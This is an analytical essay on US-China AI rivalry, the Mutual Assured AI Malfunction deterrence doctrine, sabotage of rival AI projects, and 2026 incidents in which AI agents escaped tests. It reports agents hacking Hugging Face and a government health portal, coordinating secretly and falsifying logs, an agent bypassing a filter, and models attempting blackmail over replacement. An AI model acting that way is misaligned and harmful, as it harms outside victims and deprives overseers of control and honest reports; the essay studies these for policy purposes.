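There is some evidence that Chinese officials want AGI. On 28 April 2023, less than two months after Zhu's proposal, the Politburo told officials to attach importance to developing "general artificial intelligence". State-backed researchers were already working on it. In 2021 Huawei, a development zone in Wuhan and an institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced plans for a platform that would be a basis for "autonomously controllable AGI", according to CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development*.

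The Chinese term, however, is ambiguous. According to a translator's note to Yuan's article, Chinese writers who use it usually mean AI with broad abilities, not a machine that thinks like a person. The Politburo may therefore have been asking for better versions of ChatGPT. The partners in Wuhan wanted first to use AI in the city's industry, science and commerce. CSIS's *Brain-Computer Intelligence and Human-Computer Collaboration are Important Directions for AI Development* (2023) records that Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science, used the same term in June 2023 when he called for international cooperation and "open sharing". His call for sharing suggests that he was not thinking of a weapon China hoped to get first.

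The evidence for industrial self-sufficiency is stronger, and more of it comes from people with power. Xi's two speeches dwell on chips, software and applications. In August 2025 the government launched a target under its "AI+" initiative for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70 percent use by 2027. Most delegates quoted in ChinaTalk's *Two Sessions on AI* saw the initiative as a way to modernise industry. That October, in its proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, the party called for "extraordinary measures" to make breakthroughs in chips, machine tools and basic software. One of Reuters' sources on the Shenzhen project said that China wanted the United States "100% kicked out of its supply chains".

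Some people in Washington see all this as a race to AGI. Jacob Helberg did so in November 2024, when his commission called for an American Manhattan Project, although Xi had set out his priorities five months earlier without mentioning AGI. In his report for the US Institute of Peace, Cheung describes a broader contest over science, industry and military power. He recommends a cabinet-level department for science and technology rather than a crash programme. The commission moved partly towards this view in 2026, when it warned about cheap Chinese models.

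American officials can reasonably worry about Chinese chips whatever Xi intends, because a country that makes its own advanced chips can decide to pursue AGI later. Public speeches are also poor evidence about secret projects. China worked on its EUV machine for years before outsiders learned of a prototype, and it might hide an AGI programme too. But a large programme would need hundreds of thousands of advanced chips. While these are scarce, the government would probably have to take many of them from DeepSeek, Moonshot and their competitors, and outsiders would have a good chance of noticing.

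## Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a deterrence doctrine for AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict that if the United States discovered a secret Chinese AGI programme, it would sabotage the programme, and that China would do the same to an American one. They think the two countries could turn these threats into a fairly stable stand-off, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), but the two work quite differently.

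### How MAD works

A nuclear first strike makes sense only if it destroys nearly all the other side's weapons before anyone can fire them. In the 1950s that was conceivable, because most American nuclear weapons were bombs for aircraft at a limited number of bases. A country that expects to lose its weapons in a surprise attack also has a reason to use them first.

The superpowers reduced this danger by building second-strike forces, weapons that could survive an attack and hit back. They put missiles in concrete silos and on submarines, and the Soviet Union also put some on trucks and trains. If a country had 1,000 warheads and a surprise attack destroyed 95 percent of them, the remaining 50 could still destroy the attacker's largest cities.

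Mutual assured destruction (MAD) is deterrence by punishment. Retaliation comes too late to save anyone in the country that fires back, so it is useful only as a threat. Neither side gains by striking first, because the other would still retaliate, and neither has to hurry, because it will still have weapons later. That gives people time to doubt a warning. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

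MAD also requires both sides' cities to stay exposed. A country that could shoot down the other side's last 50 warheads could strike first without suffering retaliation. So in the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the superpowers agreed to keep their missile defences small. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

### What Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which prepares training data. (Wang left a few months later to lead Meta's own attempt at superintelligence.)

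*Superintelligence Strategy* starts from the fear that one state will build superintelligence alone. That state's AI scientists might quickly invent missile defences, drones or cyberweapons that left every other country helpless. The paper describes the most likely route as an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and so speed up their own improvement. Rivals would be in danger whether or not the state kept control of the superintelligence, so they have a reason to stop the project before it finishes.

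Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of escalating steps a government could take against a rival's AI project. It starts with espionage, to learn what the rival is building and where. Next it tries covert sabotage, in which an insider or a hacker corrupts a training run so that the model performs badly. If that fails, it can openly launch a cyberattack on a data centre's cooling or power supply. The next step is physical strikes on data centres, though they think these are probably unnecessary. The last is wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating one step at a time gives the rival chances to back down.

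*Superintelligence Strategy* also suggests ways to make the stand-off safer. Governments would tell each other which projects would provoke an attack, and agree on inspections to show that a data centre is only serving ordinary customers. They would build large data centres far from cities, and develop cyberattacks good enough to make missiles unnecessary. They would also avoid heavily fortifying their AI projects. This parallels the ABM Treaty, since each side would deliberately leave something valuable exposed.

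Finally, they claim that MAIM is already "the default". States can spy on each other's AI projects and disable them, so a state that bids for dominance should expect sabotage even without a treaty. As Wildeford and Delaney complained in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, this leaves it unclear whether MAIM is a prediction or a recommendation. If it is a prediction, there should be signs of it. MIRI, a research institute that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, asked in *Refining MAIM* (2025) why nobody could yet see threats or sabotage beyond export controls. Perhaps no project is close enough to alarm anyone, or perhaps successful covert sabotage looks like an ordinary failed training run.

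### Prevention with a name borrowed from retaliation

MAIM copies mutual vulnerability from mutual assured destruction, along with the hope that fear will keep both sides from trying to dominate. But a MAIM attack comes before a rival succeeds and is meant to make that rival's AI project fail, so it is deterrence by denial. Only the top rung of the escalation ladder, where a state attacks targets unrelated to AI, is deterrence by punishment.

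Another difference is that MAIM requires the AI projects themselves to be exposed to attack, whereas under MAD the cities are exposed and the weapons are safe. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that works extensively for the US government, argues that MAIM "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD", which rested on neither side being able to strike first.

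Wildeford and Delaney listed seven features that make MAD work, including a clear red line, attacks that are easy to see and trace, and a retaliation that reliably succeeds. They found four of the seven missing from MAIM and the other three doubtful. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, replied that MAD is the wrong standard for MAIM. They argued that a state sabotages a project because it looks dangerous, not in response to an attack, so it needs neither a reliable retaliation nor proof of who did what. They compared MAIM with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

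This is a good answer, but it means that MAD's success in preventing nuclear war is no evidence for MAIM. The relevant history is of attacks on bomb programmes, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists several as precedents. Such sabotage can gain time, but the target state usually learns from it. The Allies sabotaged Germany's supply of heavy water during the Second World War. The Stuxnet computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant around 2010, and Iran replaced them. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq turned to the secret enrichment work that inspectors missed for years.

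### A simple model of the decision to sabotage

A government deciding whether to attack a rival's project can compare two quantities. It attacks if:

chance sabotage works × chance the project would succeed × loss if it did > cost of retaliation

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the sabotage has a 0.5 chance of working and the project a 0.3 chance of succeeding. The loss would be 100 and retaliation would cost 10:

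0.5 × 0.3 × 100 = 15

Fifteen is more than 10, so the government attacks. Now suppose the rival hides the project, which cuts the chance that sabotage works to 0.2:

0.2 × 0.3 × 100 = 6

The expected benefit of 6 is less than the expected loss of 10, so the state holds back. With these numbers, it does so whenever the chance of success is below one in three. A rival can therefore protect itself by hiding its project, but MAIM needs openness. A quiet hack might still be worth trying against a hidden project. If it had the same chance of working, its expected benefit would still be 6, but its expected loss might be only 2 because the rival might never trace it.

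The model treats the cost of retaliation as a single number, but 10 could be the average of very different outcomes. A 99 percent chance of losing 5 and a 1 percent chance of losing 500 also average about 10, and a leader might refuse that gamble if the 500 meant nuclear war. The model also assumes that sabotage stops the project for good. If the rival could rebuild and still succeed half the time, the benefit in the first case would fall from 15 to 7.5, and the attack would no longer be worthwhile. Finally, the model gives the government only two choices, so it cannot negotiate, and assumes it knows all four numbers.

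The biggest omission is the rival's decision. Suppose success is also worth 100 to the rival. The threat of sabotage halves its chance of success from 0.3 to 0.15, so the project's expected value falls from 30 to 15. If the project costs less than 15, the rival will still go ahead. The threat may therefore fail to deter the rival even when the attack is justified.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised this problem in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, within about a week of the proposal. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as arguing that a state that halts its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence, because threats could push a determined rival away from the riskiest methods and make it spend money on protection instead of research.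 That may be true, but a slower race is much less than the stalemate hoped for in the original paper.

### Can a government see what its rival is doing?

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold says he thinks the doctrine's main weakness is observation. Outsiders can count chips and data centres, but these reveal little about algorithms, which is partly why DeepSeek's R1 surprised Washington. American officials might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Or they might miss a new type of model and do nothing. Work spread over many laboratories is harder to follow, and progress could come faster than spies can report it. Espionage is itself provocative, since an agent who can monitor a project can usually steal from it.

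False alarms could easily outnumber real ones. Suppose spies watch 1,000 projects, of which 20 are real bids for dominance, and they flag 90 percent of the real bids and 5 percent of the others. That would produce 18 true alarms and 49 false ones, so only about 27 percent of the alarms would be correct. A false nuclear warning becomes obvious when no missile arrives, but a government that destroys a harmless data centre may never learn of its mistake.

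Nuclear tests were easier to detect than superintelligence would be. In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Iskander Rehman recalls that American and British aircraft collected radioactive particles on paper filters after the first Soviet test in 1949. Even with this evidence, some senior officials in Washington doubted that the Soviets had the bomb. Rehman expects no equivalent way to detect superintelligence.

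Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They argue that MAIM at least offers a remedy, because states that fear sabotage have a reason to accept inspections. MIRI had already called a version of this argument circular. A government wants inspections because it can't see whether its rival has crossed the line, but it is supposed to get them by threatening to attack if the rival does. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a race with poor visibility would be dangerous with or without their doctrine, but a public threat to attack certain projects gives their owners another reason to hide them.

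### Which project crosses the line?

A missile launch is unmistakable, but machines could take over AI research gradually. Wildeford and Delaney call this "salami slicing", because no single step seems worth a war. MIRI adds that training a model to write better software will probably also make it better at AI research, even if nobody intended that. MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating large amounts of compute, and accept a delay to some of AI's benefits.

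Hendrycks and Khoja do propose a threshold for disruption, the intelligence recursion. They say disruption is clearly justified if a huge fleet of AI systems is designing the next generation by itself. Responding to the worry that a recursion could be over in days or weeks, they say most projections give it months or years. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact thresholds. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid.

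That example is weaker than it looks, because everyone would know if the grid went down, and only the American response would be uncertain. With AI, a government may not know whether the forbidden event has happened. The grid may also have survived for other reasons, such as enemies saving their best attacks for a war. Ambiguity can make a rival cautious, but it is much less useful to an official who has to decide whether to attack this month.

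### Escalation and scattered targets

A state considering an attack on a data centre has to weigh the risk of retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American superintelligence to the risk of nuclear war, in which case their threat to sabotage it would not be credible. Private ownership of AI laboratories makes this harder to judge. Rehman suggests that Washington may need to declare some private ones off limits, because an adversary could otherwise treat them as a gap in America's defences.

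Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance can be considered an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defence. They admit that people do not see it that way yet, but add that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. Opinions could well change, but both governments would have to change their minds in time, and in the same way. Until then, the attacker would be striking a company that sells a legal product, and probably cutting off its customers too.

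A threat can work even if nobody would deliberately start a nuclear war over a data centre. Thomas Schelling described a "threat that leaves something to chance", in which each provocation raises the risk that events get out of hand. Kluth applied the phrase to the AI race in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors* in September 2026. The MAIM ladder seems to rely on something similar. A small act of sabotage might frighten a rival, but the fear comes from a real chance of disaster.

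The escalation ladder also depends on its lower steps continuing to work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) favours deterrence over a race but warns that better security could make covert sabotage and cyberattacks ineffective. States would then have only missiles to threaten with, a situation the paper calls "dangerously unstable".

Even missile strikes may not be enough to stop a rival's AI project. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. Developers could also spread a training run over many sites, bury some of them, or move the work after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the industry is exposed now. The biggest data centres cost billions and give off too much heat to bury easily, most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

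Both sides may be right, because damaging a project is much easier than ending it. If a three-month training run were spread evenly over ten sites and an attacker destroyed eight, the remaining two would work at a fifth of the speed, and the run would take 15 months. The rival would still get its model, but a country seven months behind could use the extra year to catch up. MIRI reports a similar pattern from war games, in which players representing the United States and China slowed each other's projects through sabotage but did not stop them. It acknowledges that the sample was small.

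### The incentive to strike early

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr argue that the worst problem with MAIM is that it rewards haste. A developer that reached superintelligence before anyone attacked might be able to block every later attack, so it would hurry to finish, and its rival would hurry to attack first. Each government would be watching for a moment that nobody can clearly identify. The result could be what they called "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in a passage Mazarr quotes. Arnold adds that each side may decide to attack because it expects the other to do so.

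If the rival will finish an underground data centre next year, and the chance that sabotage works will then drop from 0.5 to 0.2, attacking is worthwhile in the model only this year. The government therefore has a reason to act now, even if waiting would give it better information. Israel faced a similar deadline at Osirak. It bombed the reactor before Iraq had started it up, partly because bombing it later could have spread radioactive material.

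Hendrycks and Khoja again blame superintelligence itself. They write that without cooperation, rational states would escalate anyway, and a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might even choose preventive war. MAIM would let states act on these fears through warnings, limited attacks and eventually verification.

They have a point that removing the doctrine would not remove the fear. But under MAD a frightened state could make itself safer by building submarines, without trusting anyone or attacking anything. Under MAIM it is safe only while it can sabotage its rival's AI projects, and if it starts to lose that ability it has to act quickly. This is presumably why Hendrycks and colleagues want states to avoid fortifying their AI projects. That is a lot to ask, because security against foreign saboteurs also helps keep out thieves.

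### What governments have done with the idea

Neither the United States nor China has publicly adopted or formally rejected MAIM. Mazarr wrote in 2026 that neither seemed to be thinking in those terms. American officials assumed that their country was ahead and could stay ahead, while most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw a gradual contest in which using AI widely mattered as much as having the best model.

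Mazarr proposes that the two countries formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress, and that American data centres be dispersed and protected to make them harder to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends resilience over restricting the pace of AI. These proposals are closer to the original MAD than MAIM is, because they try to make a first strike pointless. They come from RAND researchers and are not government policy.

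President Trump's slogan that "whoever wins AI wins" is hard to reconcile with MAIM. Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026) contrasted his policy with the warning in *Superintelligence Strategy* that a bid for monopoly invites sabotage. A Chinese official who believed in MAIM could read the slogan as announcing such a bid. But the slogan is poor evidence of a bid for monopoly, because Trump may only mean that American companies should sell the best products.

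Chinese leaders have talked publicly about cooperation. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control" and for global rules based on consensus, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). Two months later China's state security minister wrote that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure (Gunitsky, *We're all going to die?*, 2026). MAIM begins from this kind of fear, but expressing it is far from threatening to attack American data centres.

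Governments may be preparing sabotage without saying so publicly. Hendrycks and Khoja observe that intelligence agencies and cyber commands exist to spy on rivals' technology and plan ways to disrupt it. But secret preparations can't deter a rival who doesn't know about them, so if MAIM already exists in this form, it is not yet a deterrent.

### Could AI expose nuclear submarines?

Hendrycks and colleagues also fear that superintelligence could end mutual assured destruction by letting one side find and destroy the other's second-strike forces. If those forces stay safe, a country that falls behind in AI can still threaten its rival's cities, so it has less reason to risk a war over data centres. Wildeford and Delaney think nuclear powers could probably protect their weapons well enough to keep that threat.

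In his Modern War Institute essay, Rehman explains how the danger might arise. Submarines are safe because the ocean is large and noisy. Advanced AI could combine readings from many sensors to pick out tiny changes in water temperature or a submarine's faint wake. It could also search satellite images continuously for missiles on trucks and trains.

An attacker would need to find nearly everything. Suppose a country has five submarines at sea and its enemy has a 90 percent chance of sinking each one. The chance of sinking all five is:

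0.9⁵ ≈ 59 percent

That leaves a 41 percent chance that at least one survives, and one submarine can carry dozens of warheads. But the calculation treats the five hunts as independent, and a new detection method might expose all five submarines at once. Countries with few submarines or mobile missiles are most at risk.

Rehman doubts that the searchers would keep an advantage for long, because AI helps the hiders too. Underwater drones could imitate a submarine's signature, and hackers could insert false images into a satellite feed. Both armies in Ukraine already use decoys that look like real equipment to radar and heat sensors. He expects advanced AI to "accelerate and distort" nuclear deterrence without ending it.

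Constant deception could make leaders more cautious, since an attacker could never be sure it had found every submarine. It could also lead them to build more weapons and spy more aggressively. A government that fears for its second-strike force might automate more of the decision to launch. Russia reportedly still has Perimeter, a partly automated Soviet system meant to allow retaliation if an attack cuts off the leadership. North Korea said in 2022 that it would launch a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangered its command system. A country could adopt such a system merely because it suspected that its rival's AI had found its submarines.

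## Deterrence when an AI system acts outside its owner's control

Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, governments would threaten other governments that can call off their own AI projects. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another company. Threatening OpenAI during the attack could not have stopped it, because OpenAI did not realise its agents were responsible until a week after the attack had ended.

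### The escapes of 2026

OpenAI ran about 1,200 agents in an environment it believed was isolated to test how well they could hack. Between 11 and 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem mainly to have been trying to learn how the test was scored. They also falsified logs to hide their activity, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

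Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and moved to contain them. So the victim knew about the attack before the owner did, and the owner took nine days from the first intrusion to trace it to its own agents.

Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached the Medicare portal, a government site for health data. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that OpenAI has acknowledged its agents hacked several websites, including the Medicare portal.

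Anthropic had similar failures. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models, one unreleased, had broken into three real organisations during tests it had set up incorrectly. One model's malicious software ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). The tests went back to April, so some of the break-ins may have gone unnoticed, or at least undisclosed, for about three months. Anthropic reported a fourth case in September.

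Nobody is known to have died in these incidents, but none of the victims had any part in the tests, and one was a foreign government.

### Can anyone deter the AI itself?

A government can deter an attack by threatening punishment only if it can identify its opponent. The opponent must also value something the government can harm, understand the threat, and control its own forces well enough to hold them back. The Soviet Union met all four conditions for most of the Cold War. American officials knew where it was, Soviet leaders wanted their cities to survive and read American statements closely, and their officers generally obeyed orders.

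OpenAI's agents are hard to treat as one opponent. About 700 took part in the attack and about 500 did not. Many agents can run on copies of the same model, so deleting the 700 would not remove whatever in the model led them to attack.

It is also unclear what an agent values. If METR is right about the July attack, the agents were trying to understand their test better. An owner could threaten to switch them off, but that might backfire. In *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 experiment, Anthropic let models from several developers read an invented company's emails, which showed that an executive planned to replace them. Some of them responded to the prospect of replacement by trying to blackmail him. An unaligned AI, one whose goals differ from what its owner intended, may also value nothing that people know how to take away.

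Frontier models can understand a threat, but an agent might mistake a real one for a test, because developers constantly test these models in made-up situations.

A deal with one agent would not commit the others. A Soviet leader could order every submarine home, but none of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July is known to have had similar authority over the rest. A future AI with stable goals and control over its own copies might be easier to bargain with, but it would also be far more dangerous than those agents.

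### Can anyone deter the owner?

A company is a much better target for threats. Officials can locate it, it values its revenue and its freedom to release products, and its lawyers understand what a regulator can do. The only difficulty with identifying it is the delay, and nine days is a long time for a victim government deciding whether to retaliate.

A foreign government might prefer to threaten the state where the company is based, but international law only partly supports this. A state is not usually responsible for what private companies do unless it directs them, though it must not knowingly let others use its territory to harm another country. In 1949 the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for mines that had damaged British warships in the Corfu Channel, because Albania must have known the mines were there. In July 2026 the US government could hardly have known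 what was happening, because OpenAI itself didn't know.

Once an AI system is outside its owner's control, neither the company nor the state meets the last condition, command over its own forces. The owner may be able to shut down the servers the system runs on, but it cannot order the system to stop or shut down copies that have spread to other people's computers.

Threatening the owner with a penalty can still help prevent an escape before it happens. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's agents have a 10 percent chance of escaping each year, and that security costing 5 would cut this to 2 percent. If the fine for an escape is 100, the security reduces the expected fine from 10 to 2. The company saves 8 by spending 5, so it buys the security.

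Once a system has escaped, the company owes the fine whatever it does, so the threat of the fine gives it no further reason to be careful and may even give it a reason to keep quiet. If there is a 30 percent chance that someone else will trace the escape, hiding it has an expected cost of 30, while reporting it costs 100. The government could cut the fine for reported escapes to below 30, but the security would then save the company less than 2.4 a year and no longer be worth buying. The government could instead keep the fine at 100 and add a penalty for concealment, which would have to bring the total for a hidden escape above 333.

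American aviation regulators use a version of the first approach. A pilot who breaks a rule by accident and reports it promptly can usually avoid a penalty, because regulators would rather know about the mistake. This leniency suits pilots, who already have a strong reason to avoid crashing. But an AI company may not suffer much if its system escapes and harms somebody else.

If a government promised to treat every intrusion caused by an AI system as a deliberate attack, its rivals would have a reason to regulate their companies strictly, but also a reason to deny involvement in any intrusion.

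There is some evidence that owners respond to pressure. After the July attack, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, and in September it shelved the release of a new model that did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. But on 20 September, before OpenAI shelved the release and when it already had strong reason to be careful, an agent in a training run got past a filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

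### Nuclear accidents and unauthorised launches

Mutual assured destruction was meant to deter deliberate attacks. It could not prevent a bomb from falling off an aircraft or an officer from firing a missile without orders, so both superpowers had to address those dangers separately.

In January 1961 an American B-52 broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs. One went through most of the steps towards exploding, and a single switch stopped it. Around the same time, members of Congress who toured NATO bases found American bombs on allied aircraft with one American sentry guarding them, which meant that a foreign pilot or the sentry could have started a war.

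President Kennedy ordered coded locks for the nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962. These locks, called permissive action links, keep a weapon from arming until someone enters a code held by higher command. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. American officials described the idea publicly that December, hoping the Soviets would adopt something similar. The US Navy did not put such locks on its submarine missiles during the Cold War, partly because a submarine might lose contact with whoever held the codes.

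During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a letter from Khrushchev took about half a day to reach Kennedy in translation. In June 1963 the two governments agreed to install a hotline, which carried typed messages rather than speech. The United States used it to prevent misunderstandings during the Arab-Israeli wars of 1967 and 1973, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026). After Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty* in 1967, President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow why American aircraft were heading towards the fighting.

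In September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on nuclear accidents. Each promised to keep improving its safeguards against accidental or unauthorised use, and to notify the other immediately of any unexplained incident that might involve a nuclear explosion and create a risk of war. The country that owned the weapon would make every effort to make it harmless or destroy it. Each would also tell the other if its missile-warning systems detected unidentified objects, and give advance notice of test launches that would go beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

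This agreement is a better precedent for the incidents of 2026 than anything in deterrence theory. It provides for cases where a government loses control of a weapon without meaning any harm, and requires that government to warn the other side and try to disable the weapon.

Unlike a bomb that has fallen into a field, an AI system can move, look for ways past its own controls and, as in July, alter the records that would expose it. The promise to render a weapon harmless is also harder to keep when the weapon can be copied.

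A mutiny is a closer match for an AI system acting outside its owner's control. In November 1975 a Soviet political officer, Valery Sablin, seized the warship *Storozhevoy* in Riga and took it to sea. The Soviet air force bombed it, and sailors freed the captain, who retook the ship. The Soviet government could stop its own ship because it knew within hours that the ship had gone, could find it, and could frighten the people on board. In July, OpenAI did not even know within hours that its system was acting outside its control.

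Protecting the systems an AI might target may therefore be more dependable than restricting the AI itself. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) suggests that nuclear states should hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks" in their command systems, which would block AI actions that could lead to nuclear escalation. Such barriers could protect a few hundred military systems, but they would be much harder to build around every hospital and health portal.

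### From Kissinger's proposal to the Shenzhen summit

Henry Kissinger, the former secretary of state, and the Harvard scholar Graham Allison made a well-known case for American-Chinese talks in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023), a *Foreign Affairs* article. They argued that the superpowers had learned to limit nuclear weapons only after building huge arsenals, and that AI would leave less time. They wanted President Biden and Xi Jinping to discuss the dangers in person, and scientists from both countries to advise them. They thought the old treaties could not simply be copied, partly because companies were leading AI development.

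Biden and Xi met near San Francisco in November 2023 and agreed to hold government talks on AI. Officials met once, in Geneva in May 2024. In November 2024, the two leaders affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

In the May 2025 talk calling for a grand bargain with China, Beall distinguished the contest with China for economic and military supremacy from a second race, "humanity against time, against our own creations", to build superintelligence that people can control. He warned that confusing the two "invites catastrophe". Deterrence applies to the first race. Once a superintelligence has escaped, he said, "no firewall can contain it, no treaty can bind it".

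His remedies also treat other states and AI itself as separate threats. He wanted missile defences against other states, and contingency plans in case they launched commando raids or missile strikes or tried to assassinate leading AI researchers. To guard against AI itself, he called for research into making systems do what people intend, funded on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and for shutdown mechanisms that even a superhuman AI could not override. He also feared that a government might threaten to release an unaligned AI as a doomsday weapon. Such a threat could work only until the release, because the government would then have nothing left to withhold.

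The distinction is useful, but the two races are hard to run separately because the same companies are building the same models in both. Beall wanted America to "dominate" the first by cutting through bureaucracy and using AI faster, but a company that rushes its tests to stay ahead of China makes an AI system more likely to escape its control.

At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to new talks on AI safety. Former American officials argued that such talks would also help Washington learn about China's advances and weaknesses (Chow, 2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*). By September, after the attack on Hugging Face, a group of American and Chinese security experts proposed going much further by putting nuclear systems off limits to AI, requiring human control of serious cyberattacks, and setting up a hotline for incidents involving autonomous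 AI (The Jerusalem Post, *Autonomous AI threats leave US and China minutes to prevent nuclear crisis*). If an AI interfered with a nuclear command network, leaders might have only minutes to decide whether the other government had ordered it (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*).

The US and Chinese governments accepted part of the last idea. After their September summit in Washington, they announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, in which the White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing calls it the "AI Dialogue". The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to Wu (2026, *China and the US agree to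 set up a new AI safety channel*).

The AI talks grew out of trade negotiations. China's commerce ministry said in September that the first dialogue had taken place within US-China economic consultations, Yicai reported. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Their involvement gives the talks powerful backing, but it doesn't settle who would take an emergency call if an AI agent got into a power grid at night.

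In a speech before the next summit, Bessent said the United States and China would share methods of testing AI and create a direct line for serious incidents (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions, but according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement included this. China's account said only that AI should be kept under human control and did not mention military systems. Nobody has said whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation, a question the Czech site Centrum.cz raised in *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*.

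United Daily News gave 27 November as the date of the next dialogue, but neither government appears to have published an account of it. Trump and Xi expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). New American chip restrictions had already strained relations, however, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

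The pledges of human control, made in 2024 and again in Shenzhen, limit what governments will deliberately hand over to AI. Those limits are worth having, since War on the Rocks reports that a false intelligence report generated by AI nearly "started a war" between the two countries in spring 2026. But the pledges do not cover actions that AI agents decide on themselves, such as the July agents' attack on Hugging Face. The incident channel is the only measure the two governments have agreed on that covers such actions.

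### What a channel can do when a company has the facts

Suppose an American company's AI agents get into a Chinese hospital network and shut it down, and the US government tells China's it was an accident. Christopher LaRoche, writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and quoted by The Straits Times, finds it unclear how either government would assure the other that no deliberate attack was under way.

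But a guilty government would make the same call. Suppose Beijing initially sees a 20 percent chance that the attack was deliberate. If innocent and guilty governments are equally likely to deny it, the denial gives Beijing no reason to change its estimate.

Records could change Beijing's mind. Assume that an innocent government can produce convincing logs from the company 80 percent of the time, while a guilty one can forge them 10 percent of the time. If Washington sends the logs, the chance that the attack was deliberate becomes:

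(0.2 × 0.1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8) ≈ 3 percent

If Washington fails to send them, it becomes:

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.2) ≈ 53 percent

So an honest government can end up looking guilty because a company was slow, or because the agents had tampered with the logs. If OpenAI needed nine days to recognise its own agents, a link that carries messages in seconds would have had nothing to carry for most of that time. (The company might also hesitate to show China its records, which could reveal how its models work.)

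Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents. They would then need to agree on which incidents are serious enough to pass on, and employ technical staff to handle them. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution would separate accidents during research from deliberate attacks using AI, and would have both leaders told quickly about anything affecting nuclear command systems.

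The United States has not taken Triolo's first step. No federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents, and bills that would do so have stalled in Congress, according to *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* (Lee and Hedlin, 2026). The voluntary accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September commits them to finding and fixing safety problems but not to telling regulators about them. Some states do require reports. California generally gives companies 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Even the 24-hour deadline, though quick by regulatory standards, would be very slow in a military crisis.

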